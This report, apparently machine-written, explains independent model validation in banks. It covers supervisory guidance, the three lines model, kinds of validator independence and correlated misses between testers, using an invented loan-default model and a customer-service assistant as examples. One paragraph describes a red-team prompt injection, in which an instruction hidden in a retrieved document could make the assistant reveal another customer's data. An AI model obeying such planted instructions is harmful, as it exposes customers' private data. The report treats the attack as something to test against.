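# Independent Validation of AI Systems: How Second-Line Teams Test Models They Did Not Build

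## What validation is, and two systems to be validated

In independent validation, people who did not build a model assess whether it is reliable enough for a stated use and where it fails. Banks developed the practice for the statistical models they use to grant credit, value securities and measure risk, and now also apply it to machine-learning models and applications built on language models. In this report, the builder is the team that develops, configures or fine-tunes a system, and the validator is the person or team that tests it. Validators usually work in what banks call the second line, which sets standards and challenges the business units that build and use models (the first line). Internal audit (the third line) checks that both do their work.

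The practice developed in US bank supervision. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the bulletin *Model Validation* (2000) after seeing decision makers rely on wrong estimates or read too much into a model's results, at serious cost to their banks. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 11-7, replaced the bulletin and covered the development, use and governance of models as well as their validation. In April 2026, the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which applies to machine-learning models but not to generative or agentic AI.

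### Models, applications and agents

The Federal Reserve currently defines a model as "a complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into estimates. The definition excludes spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules. In a machine-learning model, an algorithm sets the parameters by fitting them to data. A language model is a machine-learning model trained on large amounts of text to predict what text comes next.

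A language-model application surrounds a language model with other software: a search through the organisation's documents, instructions that frame each request, filters on the output, and a route to a human. An agent is an application in which the language model also chooses and takes actions, such as calling a tool or changing a record. Agency comes in degrees, and in *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, a paper drawn from work on financial applications, Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026) distinguish an assistant that only looks things up, one that calls tools, a workflow agent that updates records, and a system of several agents. They argue that validation should cover the whole application, because a fault in any component can produce a wrong answer even when the language model is strong. The OCC made much the same point about far simpler software in 2000, when it divided a model into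 inputs, processing and reports and warned that an error in any of them can make the result meaningless.

### Two systems at one bank

Two systems at an imaginary bank will serve as examples throughout.

The bank's own data scientists built the first system, a loan-default model. It estimates the probability that an applicant for a personal loan will default within twelve months, from inputs such as income, existing debts and past repayments. The model is gradient-boosted, meaning it sums the outputs of several hundred small decision trees. The training algorithm adds the trees one at a time, fitting each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones. Such a model can pick up combinations of inputs that a simple formula would miss, but nobody can see how it works by reading a single equation. The lending department declines any applicant whose estimated probability of default is above a cutoff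 of 10%.

The cutoff depends on how much the bank earns from a repaid loan and how much it loses on a defaulted one. Suppose these amounts are *g* = $800 and *L* = $7,200. At a default probability *p*, the expected profit is (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL*, which is positive only while *p* is below *g*/(*g* + *L*), here 800/8,000, or 10%. If the model estimates 7% for an applicant whose true probability is 16%, the bank makes the loan and loses $480 on average. If it estimates 16% when the true probability is 7%, the bank rejects a creditworthy applicant and forgoes $240 in expected profit. Errors that fall mainly on one group of applicants may also amount to unlawful discrimination.

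The second system is a customer-service assistant that uses a language model trained by a vendor (an outside company that supplies a model, data or a complete AI product). The bank's digital team wrote the instructions, collected fee schedules, product terms and policies, and connected the assistant to the complaints system. That team is the builder, although it did not train the model. When a customer types a question, a search component retrieves passages from the bank's documents, the software puts them in a prompt with the question, and the vendor's model writes a reply. If the customer wants to complain, the assistant can open a ticket for complaints staff.

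A chatbot's mistake often does little harm in any one conversation, but the organisation that deploys the chatbot has to answer for it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man booked a flight after his grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot told him he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, but the airline's policy did not allow this. The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate, and awarded $650.88 in damages, as Thompson (2024) reports in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*. In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany ordered a cosmetic surgery clinic to stop its chatbot from falsely presenting two doctors as specialists, as Eckert (2026) describes in *Liability for AI*. According to the law firm CMS, the clinic had argued that it was not responsible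 for the chatbot's statements. The judgment was not yet final when Eckert wrote.

The ticket function adds a different kind of failure, because the assistant could hold a fluent and polite conversation without opening a ticket. *Chatbots in consumer finance*, published by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), quotes a complaint about a similar failure from a customer who had used a bank's chat service to dispute a transaction. The first agent promised an open dispute and a conditional credit within 48 hours, but neither appeared. A second agent confirmed that the first had opened nothing, made the same promise and could not supply a case number. Two days later the customer was talking to a third. The complaint does not make clear whether these agents were software or people. The CFPB also warns that a chatbot may not recognise that a customer is invoking a legal right.

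### Validation and the activities around it

Several other activities resemble validation and often supply evidence for it. They differ in the question that each sets out to settle.

| Activity | Who usually does it | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Builder's testing | The builder | Does the system do what we meant it to do? |
| Verification | Builder or validator | Does the deployed system match its specification? |
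| Validation | The validator | Is it reliable enough for this use, and where does it fail? |
| Benchmarking | Builder or validator | How does it compare with another model, or on a shared test? |
| Red-teaming | People acting as attackers | What harm can someone cause by trying? |
| Audit | Internal audit | Did builders and validators do their work, and do the controls function? |
| Certification | An outside body | Does it meet a published standard? |

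Validation can use the same techniques as the builder's own testing, but it differs in who runs them and what that person stands to gain. The Federal Reserve and OCC treated the developer as an important source of information about a model, but never as the only basis for judging it.

An example from *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) shows how verification and validation differ. Ahmadi Achachlouei planted faults in a synthetic credit scorecard with one input, utilisation, which ranges from 0 to 1. The scorecard assigns a weight *w* to each range of utilisation, computes *z* = −2.0 − 0.8*w*, and converts *z* into a default probability, 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). It then converts that probability into a score and approves applicants who score at least 550. In one variant, the specification gives the highest range a weight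 of −0.4, but the deployed software uses +0.7. For an applicant in that range, the estimated default probability falls from about 16% to about 7% and the score rises from 536 to 561, so the applicant is approved instead of declined. Ahmadi Achachlouei caught the mistake through verification, running a reference version and the deployed version on the same 40 inputs and finding that ten of the results failed.

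In another variant, comparing the code with its specification turned up nothing because the fault was not in the code. The model predicted 20 defaults in one segment of borrowers, but there were 45, and the developer's note still described the model's calibration (the match between predicted and actual default rates) as acceptable. To find this fault, someone has to question the developer's note and compare predictions with what borrowers did, segment by segment. Bank validators had encountered the limits of verification well before this. In *The role of the Model Validation function*, Elices (2012), then head of equity model validation at Santander, observed that after the 2008 crisis testing the implementation was "no longer enough", and that risk departments had become more concerned with what their models could not do.

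Benchmarking means different things to credit modellers and language-model engineers. In bank guidance, it means comparing a model's inputs and outputs with those of another model or data source, such as comparing the loan-default model with a credit bureau's score. Among language-model developers, it usually means a score on a public set of test questions. Neither is enough to show that a system is fit for use. Two credit models can agree and both be wrong. A language model that scores well on general financial questions may still misread the bank's own policies or local terminology, so Payzun and colleagues regard benchmark scores as an input to validation, not a substitute for it.

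Red-teaming is narrower than validation. A red team might hide an instruction in a document that the assistant will retrieve, an attack called prompt injection, and see whether the assistant then reveals another customer's data. The result is useful evidence about attackers but little evidence of how often ordinary customers get a wrong fee. Certification is too general, because a general standard cannot cover one bank's documents, customers and cutoff. Reputation is even weaker evidence. In 2000 the OCC called it a common misconception that the processing in vendor models needs no validation because these models have "met the market test", and reported that banks which applied good validation procedures to them often found material errors. The OCC gave no count, but as a supervisor it could see across many banks.

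### Model risk, materiality and effective challenge

Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. The two causes need different remedies. A loan-default model with a coding error is wrong. A sound model trained on personal loans is misused if the lending department starts applying it to small businesses, and fixing the code will not help. The Federal Reserve now defines model risk by its "adverse financial consequences", which covers the bank's $480 more readily than the refused applicant's loss.

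How much effort validators should spend on a model depends largely on its materiality, which is how important its output is, given the model's purpose and the size of what it affects. Complexity and poor data raise the risk within a model, but a complicated model that influences nothing important is still immaterial. The loan-default model is material on both counts, since it determines who gets credit across a whole portfolio. The assistant's materiality is harder to judge. Most conversations involve small sums, but some customers will be trying to exercise a legal right, and the volume can be very large. The CFPB cites an estimate that 37% of the US population used a bank's chatbot in 2022.

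Effective challenge is critical analysis by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. A validator who understands gradient boosting and is independent of the builder still does not provide effective challenge if the lending department can ignore the findings.

### From proposal to monitoring

In *Lessons From Model Risk Management in Financial Institutions for Academic Research*, Alaghmandan and Streltchenko (2024), both on the staff of Canada's bank supervisor, describe the life of a bank model in stages. With small changes, the same stages fit the assistant.

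A model starts in a business unit, with a business case that states its purpose, where the bank will use it and what resources it needs. A manager becomes the model owner and is responsible for its risk from then on. The owner cannot belong to the validation or audit team. The bank enters the model in its inventory, a register that lists each model's purpose, inputs, outputs, restrictions on use and responsible people. For the assistant, a useful entry also lists the version of the vendor's model, the document collection and the ticket tool, since a change to any of them can alter the assistant's behaviour. The bank then assigns a risk tier, which determines how thorough the validation will be and how often the validator will repeat it.

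Next, the builder tests the system. Testing the loan-default model includes scoring loans that the training algorithm never saw, some of them from a later period. Testing the assistant includes asking it questions that the team already knows the answers to. The builder then hands over an evidence pack, meaning the records, data, test results and access that the validator needs. The validator examines the design, repeats some of the builder's tests, adds others and writes up the findings. The findings include known limitations, which are the documented conditions under which people should not rely on the model or should do so only with extra controls.

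The model is then approved, approved with conditions, or rejected. With conditional approval, for example, the bank might let the assistant answer questions about fees while staff keep opening tickets themselves until the builder has fixed a fault in the tool. Banks sometimes put a model into use before validation is complete because of an urgent business need. In that case, the Federal Reserve advises them to inform the people concerned of the model's limitations and to consider controls such as limits on its use or closer monitoring.

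Monitoring begins at launch. Alaghmandan and Streltchenko write that if a model's performance falls short of the requirements set during validation, the bank must stop using the model while reviewing it. A default within twelve months can take the full twelve months to appear, so the loan-default model may perform poorly for most of a year before its outcomes show it. A missing ticket can be discovered within days, when the customer writes again. But the vendor may also replace the assistant's language model in that time, and the bank would then have to test the application again even though its own staff had not changed it.

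## How the three lines divide the work on an AI system

When a vendor replaces the language model behind the bank's assistant, someone at the bank has to notice, someone has to retest the application, and someone has to check that this happened. Most banks divide this work using the three-lines model. Its origins are obscure, but Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, dates the first explicit mention to about 2003. It spread after the 2007–08 financial crisis, when supervisors began to recommend it. In a 2021 survey that Schuett cites, 88% of 415 chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland said their organisations had adopted it, and among financial institutions the figure was 96%.

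### Roles, reporting lines and limits

The Institute of Internal Auditors set out the usual version of the three lines model in *The Three Lines of Defense in Effective Risk Management and Control* (2013). First-line managers build controls into their processes and fix them when they fail. The second line, which includes risk management and compliance, monitors those controls and reports mainly to senior management. Internal audit, the third line, reports to the governing body, normally the board of directors.

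The IIA's revised version, the *Three Lines Model* (2020), omits the word "defence". The old name suggested that the aim was to control and avoid risk, according to *Explained* (2020) from the Chartered IIA, the UK professional body for internal auditors.

The IIA holds the first line responsible for managing risk even where the law requires an independent second line, so the lending department still answers for bad loans made with a model that the validator approved. The second line is not fully independent, because it is part of management. Even when a chief risk officer reports directly to the board, the IIA considers internal audit's assurance more objective. Internal audit, the third line, may not take management decisions or give assurance on work that it runs or has recently run. If the head of internal audit also takes charge of AI compliance, for example, the board needs a qualified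 outsider to examine that work.

In 2013 the IIA accepted combined lines only in exceptional situations, especially in small organisations. Since 2020 it has treated the lines as roles rather than departments, and has allowed a team or even one person to hold both first- and second-line roles. Taken literally, this would let data scientists act as challengers of their own models. The requirement to separate builders from validators therefore has to come from elsewhere, and in banks it comes mostly from supervisors.

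### From problem definition to retirement

The IIA wrote for organisations in general and did not describe the stages of a model's life. *The application of Artificial Intelligence in banks* (Tammenga, 2020) is more specific and uses roles that Burt and colleagues proposed in 2018. In the first line, business owners understand the problem, data owners are responsible for the data, and data scientists create and maintain the model. In the second line, validators review technical accuracy and governance staff review legal risk. The table applies this division to the bank's two systems.

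| Stage | First line produces | Second line produces | Third line checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem definition | Statement of purpose, permitted uses and unwanted outcomes | Written challenge; risk tier | Whether the inventory lists every system in use |
| Data selection | List of sources, with reasons for leaving data out | Questions about gaps and legal limits | Whether the records match the data |
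| Development | The system, test results and evidence pack | Standards for the builder to meet | Whether the standards exist and builders follow them |
| Validation | Answers and repairs | Report with findings and known limitations | Whether validators ran the tests they reported |
| Launch | Owner's decision to use the system | Approval, conditions or rejection | Whether the owner met the conditions |
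| Monitoring | Performance figures, incident log, notices of change | Review of the figures; decision to validate again | Whether the figures are right and anyone acted on them |
| Retirement | Shutdown plan and archived records | Confirmation that nothing still depends on the system | Whether the shutdown took place |

For the loan-default model, the lending department starts by writing down what it wants to predict and what it wants to avoid. Tammenga recommends that everyone with a stake in the model challenge this document, since data scientists may be best at describing the desired outcomes and lawyers the ones that could create liability. The digital team and the complaints department have to agree on what the assistant should count as a complaint. If "I want my fee back" does not count, the assistant will never open a ticket for it, and later tests of the ticket tool will not reveal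 the problem.

The data scientists then choose which past loans to train on. A validator might ask why they included loans from a period when payment holidays hid missed payments. The assistant depends on documents that the digital team selects, but the department that sets the fees owns the fee schedule and must withdraw it when it goes out of date.

During development the second line has to be careful about how it helps. Suppose a validator notices that the assistant's instructions do not cover a failure of the ticket tool. The validator can report the gap, let the digital team write the missing instruction, and then test it. The assistant may work just as well if the validator writes the instruction, but the validator will then be testing their own work. The IIA's 2013 paper allows second-line functions to intervene directly in changing controls, which suits a compliance department better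 than a validation team. Developers also need to explain some choices while they still remember the reasons. Tammenga wants them to record any decision to give up explainability for accuracy, and wants other functions to challenge it. The bank's data scientists would have to show how much accuracy they gained by using several hundred trees instead of a simple formula.

After launch, the digital team might count the conversations in which a customer asked to complain and compare that number with the tickets opened. The second line sets the size of the gap that triggers a new validation. Internal audit could try to trace each of fifty such conversations to a ticket, to check whether the digital team's count was right and whether the validator responded to it. It would leave the second line to judge whether the assistant is fit for use.

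Retirement is easy to neglect. The lending department may stop using the loan-default model while the finance department still uses its estimates to set aside money for losses. The vendor may withdraw the model behind the assistant and so decide when the assistant retires, which means the owner needs a fallback and someone has to take over the open tickets. Tammenga would adjust the second and third lines' involvement at every stage to the model's materiality. A tool that sorts internal post would not need most of this work.

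### Where the lines blur

Few organisations divide the work as neatly as the table does. Soin, Varoutsa and Taylor (2020), in *Blurred lines*, interviewed 19 financial services professionals, nine in the first line and ten in the second, and found that firms interpreted the model differently. Many in the first line saw it as new labels for existing practices. The trade publication Risk.net reports in *The three lines of defence* that many banks, including HSBC, Deutsche Bank and Santander, have revised their frameworks. Some added intermediate lines, and others assigned staff by activity instead of by function. The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body, warns in *3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023) that intermediate lines, which have names such as "1.5" and "1B", can fragment responsibility and duplicate work.

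Schuett places a legal team in the first line if it is itself responsible for ensuring compliance, and in the second if it has no power to decide and only supports those who do. Asking who decides and who only advises or challenges also helps with four cases that come up often with AI.

The second line may itself have built the bank's loan-default model. Tammenga observes that the department that develops a bank's credit models is often part of the risk management function, and data scientists who report to the chief risk officer sit in the second line. Fraud detection and the monitoring of suspicious transactions can raise the same problem, because compliance staff may help develop the tools. Tammenga concludes that a separate function must then provide the independent validation and challenge, and that internal audit must also be involved. A bank too small for a separate function could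 use data scientists who have no connection with the project. If internal audit built an AI tool, the bank would need assurance from outside, though Tammenga had found no such tools. Separate teams do not fully solve the problem, because the chief risk officer may oversee both and want the model in use.

Buying a finished product creates the opposite problem, because nobody inside the organisation built it. Suppose the bank had bought a complete chatbot instead of assembling its own assistant. The procurement team negotiated the contract but does not talk to customers, and the vendor is outside the bank's three lines. The IIA defines the first line as whoever delivers the service, so the head of customer service owns the risk. That person also has to obtain what a builder would normally supply, including test results and a description of how the product works, and should ask for these before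 the bank signs. Otherwise the validator may be the first person at the bank to test the product. The second line would then be doing the first line's work, and nobody would be left to challenge it.

When business users write the prompts, their changes can look too small to need review. A complaints manager might add "Try to resolve the problem before opening a ticket" to the assistant's instructions. The number of tickets falls, which the manager may take as success even though some of the missing tickets could belong to customers who were exercising a legal right. The manager acted as a builder, so the change needs the same record and tests as a change to the code. The second line's standard should state which changes the first line may make after its own tests and which must go back to the validator, so that validators don't end up reviewing every trivial edit or none at all.

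Central AI teams are harder to assign to one line because they often have the most expertise. A team that writes the bank's standard for chatbots and also builds the assistant can, even in good faith, write a standard that its own design already meets. The IIA permits one team to do both, but the bank can still have people outside the team approve the standard and validate the assistant. If only the central team understands language models well enough to validate the assistant, the bank has to hire or borrow someone else who does. Labelling half the team "second line" would not solve the problem if both halves still report to a manager whose bonus depends on the launch.

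### Companies that develop advanced AI

Schuett applies the three lines to the companies that build the most capable models, which might include the assistant's vendor. The first line runs from the heads of research projects and products up to an executive, such as the chief technology officer, who has final responsibility. Schuett advises against splitting that responsibility between executives because it dilutes accountability. The second line consists mainly of the risk, legal and compliance teams. Schuett would generally leave out the technical safety and ethics teams, since their members rarely regard themselves as responsible for risk management. The third line is internal audit, possibly with help from an independent ethics board, and it could commission a red team to check whether the first two lines had missed a risk. In 2022 Schuett found no public sign that large technology companies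 or AI laboratories had adopted the model, although the large companies did have internal auditors.

Schuett expects three main benefits from the model. Assigning responsibilities would expose gaps, such as a risk that two teams each believe the other is handling. Auditors would find safety practices that exist on paper but do not work, which Schuett considers one of the best arguments for the model. The board would also have a source of information that does not depend on the executives it oversees. Schuett admits that the whole case rests on plausibility rather than robust evidence. He also expects little effect on hiring and considers the benefit of avoiding duplicated work overstated.

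Three years later, the EU adopted a similar division. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code (2025) covers only models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to 5 to 15 companies. Signatories must allocate four responsibilities, and the chapter describes one arrangement that is presumed to be sufficient.

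| Responsibility in the Code | Nearest role in the three-lines model | Who holds it | Lighter version for small firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Governing body | A board committee or independent body | One member of the supervisory board |
| Ownership | First line | Executives in charge of research or products, and their managers | None |
| Support and monitoring | Second line | An executive such as a chief risk officer | At least one executive |
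| Assurance | Third line | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate | Periodic assessment by the supervisory board |

The match is close, down to a "cascading responsibility structure" for managers, a phrase the IIA also used in 2013. The Code is stricter than the IIA's current model in one respect, because it bars the executive responsible for support and monitoring from also running the activities that create the risk, such as research and product development. The lighter terms for small firms do not repeat this prohibition. The Code also assigns risk assessments to the second line but makes the first line responsible for managing the assessment process, so a developer must still decide who runs which test. The chapter does not cover the bank, and a vendor could follow it in full without ever checking whether its model quotes the bank's overdraft fee correctly.

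### Criticisms and replies

The most serious criticism of the three lines is that they make people feel safer than they are. Davies and Zhivitskaya (2018), in *Three Lines of Defence*, ask whether spreading responsibility reduces accountability, because when several people are in charge nobody really is. The UK Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards had been harsher in *Changing banking for good* (2013), finding that the system appeared to have promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security" (quoted in Rhizome's *Who's on first, what's on second, who's covering third?*, 2019). The Chartered IIA, the UK body for internal auditors, concedes in *Risk management and internal audit* that the model cannot guarantee success, especially where the lines do not challenge each other effectively. It summarises the Commission's diagnosis as blurred lines and a front line whose status dominated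 the others' because it earned the bank's revenue. The Commission wanted the lines kept separate and the control functions given distinct authority. The IIA's later decision to allow blended roles is hard to reconcile with that advice.

The second line's lack of skill and standing may be a bigger problem than structure. Arndorfer and Minto (2015), in *The “four lines of defence model” for financial institutions*, point out that an independent second line may still lack the expertise to validate complex models, and that first-line staff are usually better paid and more senior. They describe how Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at Société Générale, held unauthorised positions for more than a year. Back-office and risk-control staff opened several inquiries into the irregularities, but nobody challenged his false answers forcefully enough. A validator who asks the builder about an odd result and records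 the explanation without challenging it makes the same mistake, even if the builder is honestly mistaken. The third line can also fail, as at UBS, where internal auditors found control weaknesses at the desk trading US mortgage derivatives but took months to finalise their report.

Arndorfer and Minto propose a fourth line consisting of external auditors and supervisors, who would share information regularly with internal audit. They acknowledge that poor information flows could create new problems and that extra disclosure might change people's behaviour for the worse. Schuett reports Davies and Zhivitskaya's reply that more lines would overcomplicate the system and that neither firms nor regulators want structural changes. A simpler objection for model validation is that even if outsiders notice that the second line cannot understand a gradient-boosted model, the bank still has to hire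 someone who can.

Sources also disagree about duplicated work. The law firm Burges Salmon, in *FMSB publishes spotlight review on the three lines model*, reports that the FMSB credits the model with focusing attention on risk management but criticises it for isolated knowledge, disputed accountability and excessive duplication. In a later review, the FMSB (2026) adds that problems can persist or recur when responsibility is spread across first- and second-line teams without clear end-to-end accountability. It prefers to leave ownership with the decision-makers closest to the risk, supported by an expert second line. Schuett is more tolerant of duplication, at least for catastrophic risks, where a gap would be far worse than a repeated test. Similar reasoning applies to validation. Rerunning the builder's accuracy test on the loan-default model takes little work and can catch an error, but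 two teams that keep separate lists of the assistant's faults will soon disagree about which ones remain open.

Schuett found no high-quality study of the three lines model's effect on risk. Research on internal audit alone is somewhat better. In one survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units, but perceived risk is a poor substitute for losses or errors. A study of the 500 largest Danish companies linked closer adherence to first- and second-line practices with better financial performance, which does not show whether those practices reduce risk. Past scandals are only weak evidence against the model because banks may have implemented it badly, and its popularity is weak evidence for it because organisations copy one another. The model's effect is hard to measure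 because researchers cannot easily assign companies to different structures at random, and companies implement the model in different ways. Schuett suspects that how a company implements the three lines matters more than whether it has them.

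## What makes a validator independent, and what independence buys

A validator's independence depends on whom it reports to, who chose the tests, who paid for them and who supplied the data. An organisation chart shows only the first of these. A validator can be independent in some of these respects but not others, and even one that is independent in all of them can miss an important fault.

### Kinds of independence

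IEEE 1012, the software verification and validation standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE, 2004), distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. The current edition (IEEE, 2025) also covers systems and hardware.

Testers are technically independent if they took no part in development and form their own view of the problem and of how the system solves it. They are managerially independent if they choose what to test, how and when, and can send their findings to management without the developers' approval. They are financially independent if someone other than the developers controls the testing budget. The US National Academies warn that critical deadlines and tight budgets can together push managers to cut independent testing when large software changes require more of it.

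IEEE counts separate tools as part of technical independence, but it lets testers share standard or very expensive tools with developers if the testers first check that the tools do not hide errors. This exception covers many of the tools used in machine learning. The bank's data scientists and its validator will probably use the same open-source library for gradient boosting, and writing a second one would waste money. The validator does not need to share a script that counts defaults within twelve months, because it can write its own in an afternoon. Data deserves separate treatment too, because a machine-learning model gets its parameters from data and a fault there can pass through every later test.

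| Kind of independence | What the validator controls | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Their own view of the problem | The validator tests only the risks that the builder listed |
| Managerial | Choice of tests, timing and recipients of the report | The lending department softens the findings before anyone else reads them |
| Financial | The testing budget | The digital team overspends and cancels the last round of tests |
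| Data | The source and selection of test cases | The builder's file already leaves out applicants with no recorded income |
| Tools | The software that runs and scores the tests | Builder and validator use one scoring script and share its bug |

Suppose the lending department hires a consultancy to validate the loan-default model. The consultants never worked on the model and bring their own software, but the department pays them and decides whether to hire them again. The bank's own validators don't depend on the department for their pay, but they lose much of the benefit of that independence if they run every test on a file that the data scientists prepared.

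Validators can also lose their independence over time. *Definition of V&V and IV&V*, from Malaysia's government digital agency (JDN), requires independence at every stage from requirements to maintenance. That is hard to maintain, because a validator who suggested improvements in earlier reviews is partly judging their own ideas in later ones. Alaghmandan and Streltchenko would keep validators from using a model, as well as from owning or developing it. A validator who relies on the model's estimates for other work has a reason to want it approved.

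### Incentives, competence and influence

Under SR 11-7, the former US guidance, effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence. Incentives are stronger when challengers are separate from development and when pay and culture support their work. Competence means the technical knowledge and modelling skill to criticise the model. Influence comes from formal authority, standing in the organisation and the support of senior management.

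Each condition can exist without the others. A new validator whose bonus rewards thorough work has the right incentives, but may never have tested a gradient-boosted model and may have no way to delay a launch. A data scientist who helped build the loan-default model understands it well, but wants it to launch and cannot overrule the head of lending. The chief risk officer can stop the launch, but may not know how the model works and may already have promised it to the board by June.

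Managerial and financial independence mainly improve the validator's incentives. Separate data, separate tools and a fresh view of the problem make the validator more likely to notice something the builder overlooked. But none of these makes the validator competent or requires the lending department to fix anything, so a bank could fully meet IEEE's definition and still have no effective challenge.

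### The argument for a separate tester

Arthur and Nance (2000), in *Verification and Validation Without Independence*, wrote for people who build simulations, a field in which conference sessions had discussed how little anyone used independent testing. Their subtitle calls its absence "a recipe for failure". That is too strong as a general rule, since plenty of software works well after only its builders have tested it. The argument for separation is more specific, and it needs four premises:

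1. Builders have reasons to want their model to pass.
2. Those reasons affect which tests they run and report.
3. A separate tester makes different mistakes.
4. The tester's findings can change what happens to the model.

If any of these is false, the bank is paying for a second team and getting little in return.

The bank's data scientists have reasons to want their model launched. They may get a bonus, and they will certainly finish a long project and gain the lending department's goodwill. But they also have a reason to find faults that the validator lacks, because they will have to repair a model that fails. That reason is weaker for the loan-default model, whose builders may have moved on to other work before its losses appear, than for the assistant, whose mistakes can reach them within days. Separating validators from builders changes the motives but does not remove them, because validators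 have their own, such as staying on good terms with the lending department or producing enough findings to justify their jobs.

Testing can be biased even when the testers are honest. Suppose the data scientists try ten equally good versions of the model, and chance moves each version's test score up or down independently, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the team reports only the best of the ten scores, that score will on average be about 1.5 points too high. The bank should fix the tests in advance and have software run and record all of them, which would prevent much of this bias without a second team. But someone still has to choose the tests, and the digital team might choose five hundred questions about fees and include no customer who complains without using the word "complaint".

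A separate tester also knows less than the builder. The data scientists may remember that one branch recorded missed payments differently for six months, a fact that no test would reveal to an outsider. Elices wanted validators to have a good working relationship with the trading desks so that they would know how their policies affected profits and losses. Alaghmandan and Streltchenko rely more on documentation, which should be detailed enough for a third party to repeat the development. Both approaches are compatible with independence if the validator decides what to conclude. But a validator who has heard the builder give a persuasive reason for leaving out a group of borrowers is less likely to test that group. Validators can reduce this risk by writing down the faults they expect before they talk to the builder.

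The fourth premise has the largest practical costs, because a validator who can hold up a launch will sometimes hold up a good model. Suppose the new loan-default model would decline 100 applicants a month whom the old model wrongly accepts, each with a true default probability of 16%. The bank loses an average of $480 on each of these loans, so a three-month delay for validation costs it $144,000. The delay is worthwhile only if the expected savings from the faults that validation finds exceed that amount.

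Banks can reduce the delay by having validators check only that the documents are complete. This appeals to everyone involved because it is cheap, quick and unlikely to cause disagreement, but it removes most of the benefit of validation. A validator who confirms that the evidence pack contains a section on data quality has learned almost nothing about the data. This kind of check may even be worse than having no validator, because the lending department will treat the approval as evidence that the model is sound.

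### Shared blind spots

How much a second tester adds depends on whether the two people miss the same faults. Let *p* be the share of faults that each of them misses, and ρ the correlation between their misses. If we score each fault 1 when a person misses it and 0 when they find it, the correlation is

ρ = (share that both miss − *p*²) / *p*(1 − *p*)

and therefore

share that both miss = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

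Suppose the builder and the validator each miss 10% of faults. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of faults. If their errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. Out of 1,000 faults, the builder misses 100. The validator finds 90 of those if the errors are independent, but only 45 if ρ is 0.5.

| Correlation between misses | Faults that both miss | Share of the builder's missed faults that the validator finds |
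|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.75 | 7.75% | 22.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

A less skilled validator can therefore leave fewer faults undiscovered than a more skilled one who thinks like the builder. If the builder misses 10% of faults, a validator who independently misses 30% leaves 3% undiscovered (0.1 × 0.3), while one who misses 10% with a correlation of 0.5 leaves 5.5%. The validator still needs enough skill to find the hard faults, which builders also tend to miss.

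Errors can correlate even between people who have never met. Suppose that out of 100 faults, 80 are easy and both people always find them. The other 20 are hard, and each person finds only half of them, so each misses 10. If chance alone decides which hard faults each one finds, both will miss the same 5 on average, a correlation of about 0.44. Giving the two people different managers, budgets and offices would not change this figure. To lower it, the bank would have to make the hard faults easier to find, for instance by giving the validator different data or a different method. A validator who deliberately looks where the builder did not can lower the correlation further, even to slightly below zero.

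Nobody knows how closely two given teams' misses are correlated, because the faults that both miss are not in the record. A bank could estimate the correlation by planting faults, as Ahmadi Achachlouei did in a synthetic credit scorecard, and recording which ones each team finds. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, which would make the estimate too optimistic.

Language models add a new source of shared errors. If the digital team uses a vendor's model to write test questions for the assistant, and the validator uses the same model to score the answers, the two teams share its blind spots even if they report to different managers. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), Federal Reserve staff writing in their own names, show mathematically that when many AI agents use one underlying model, adding more agents does not dilute the risk they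 share. Their parameters are illustrative and their subject is the financial system, but the logic applies to testing. If a language model cannot recognise 5% of the assistant's wrong answers, a hundred copies of it will miss the same 5%. Using a different vendor's model may help, though less than one might hope, because the errors of different language models also correlate.

### An experiment with who pays the auditor

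The best evidence on the incentives of outside testers comes from pollution control. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant has chosen and paid its own auditor. Under the existing safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and risked losing their certification for false reports. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) examined whether a different arrangement would produce more honest reports in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

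Working with the state regulator, they took 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat and placed about half in a treatment group at random. The treatment had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
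- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

The control plants kept hiring their own auditors. They reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, less than the usual cost of taking the required samples and having a laboratory analyse them, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

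Their reports support that suspicion. Auditors of the control plants reported 93% of particulate matter readings from boiler chimneys as within the legal limit, and 73% as in the narrow band between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. When the engineering colleges measured the same chimneys, 59% of readings were above the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the control group's audit readings falsely showed compliance.

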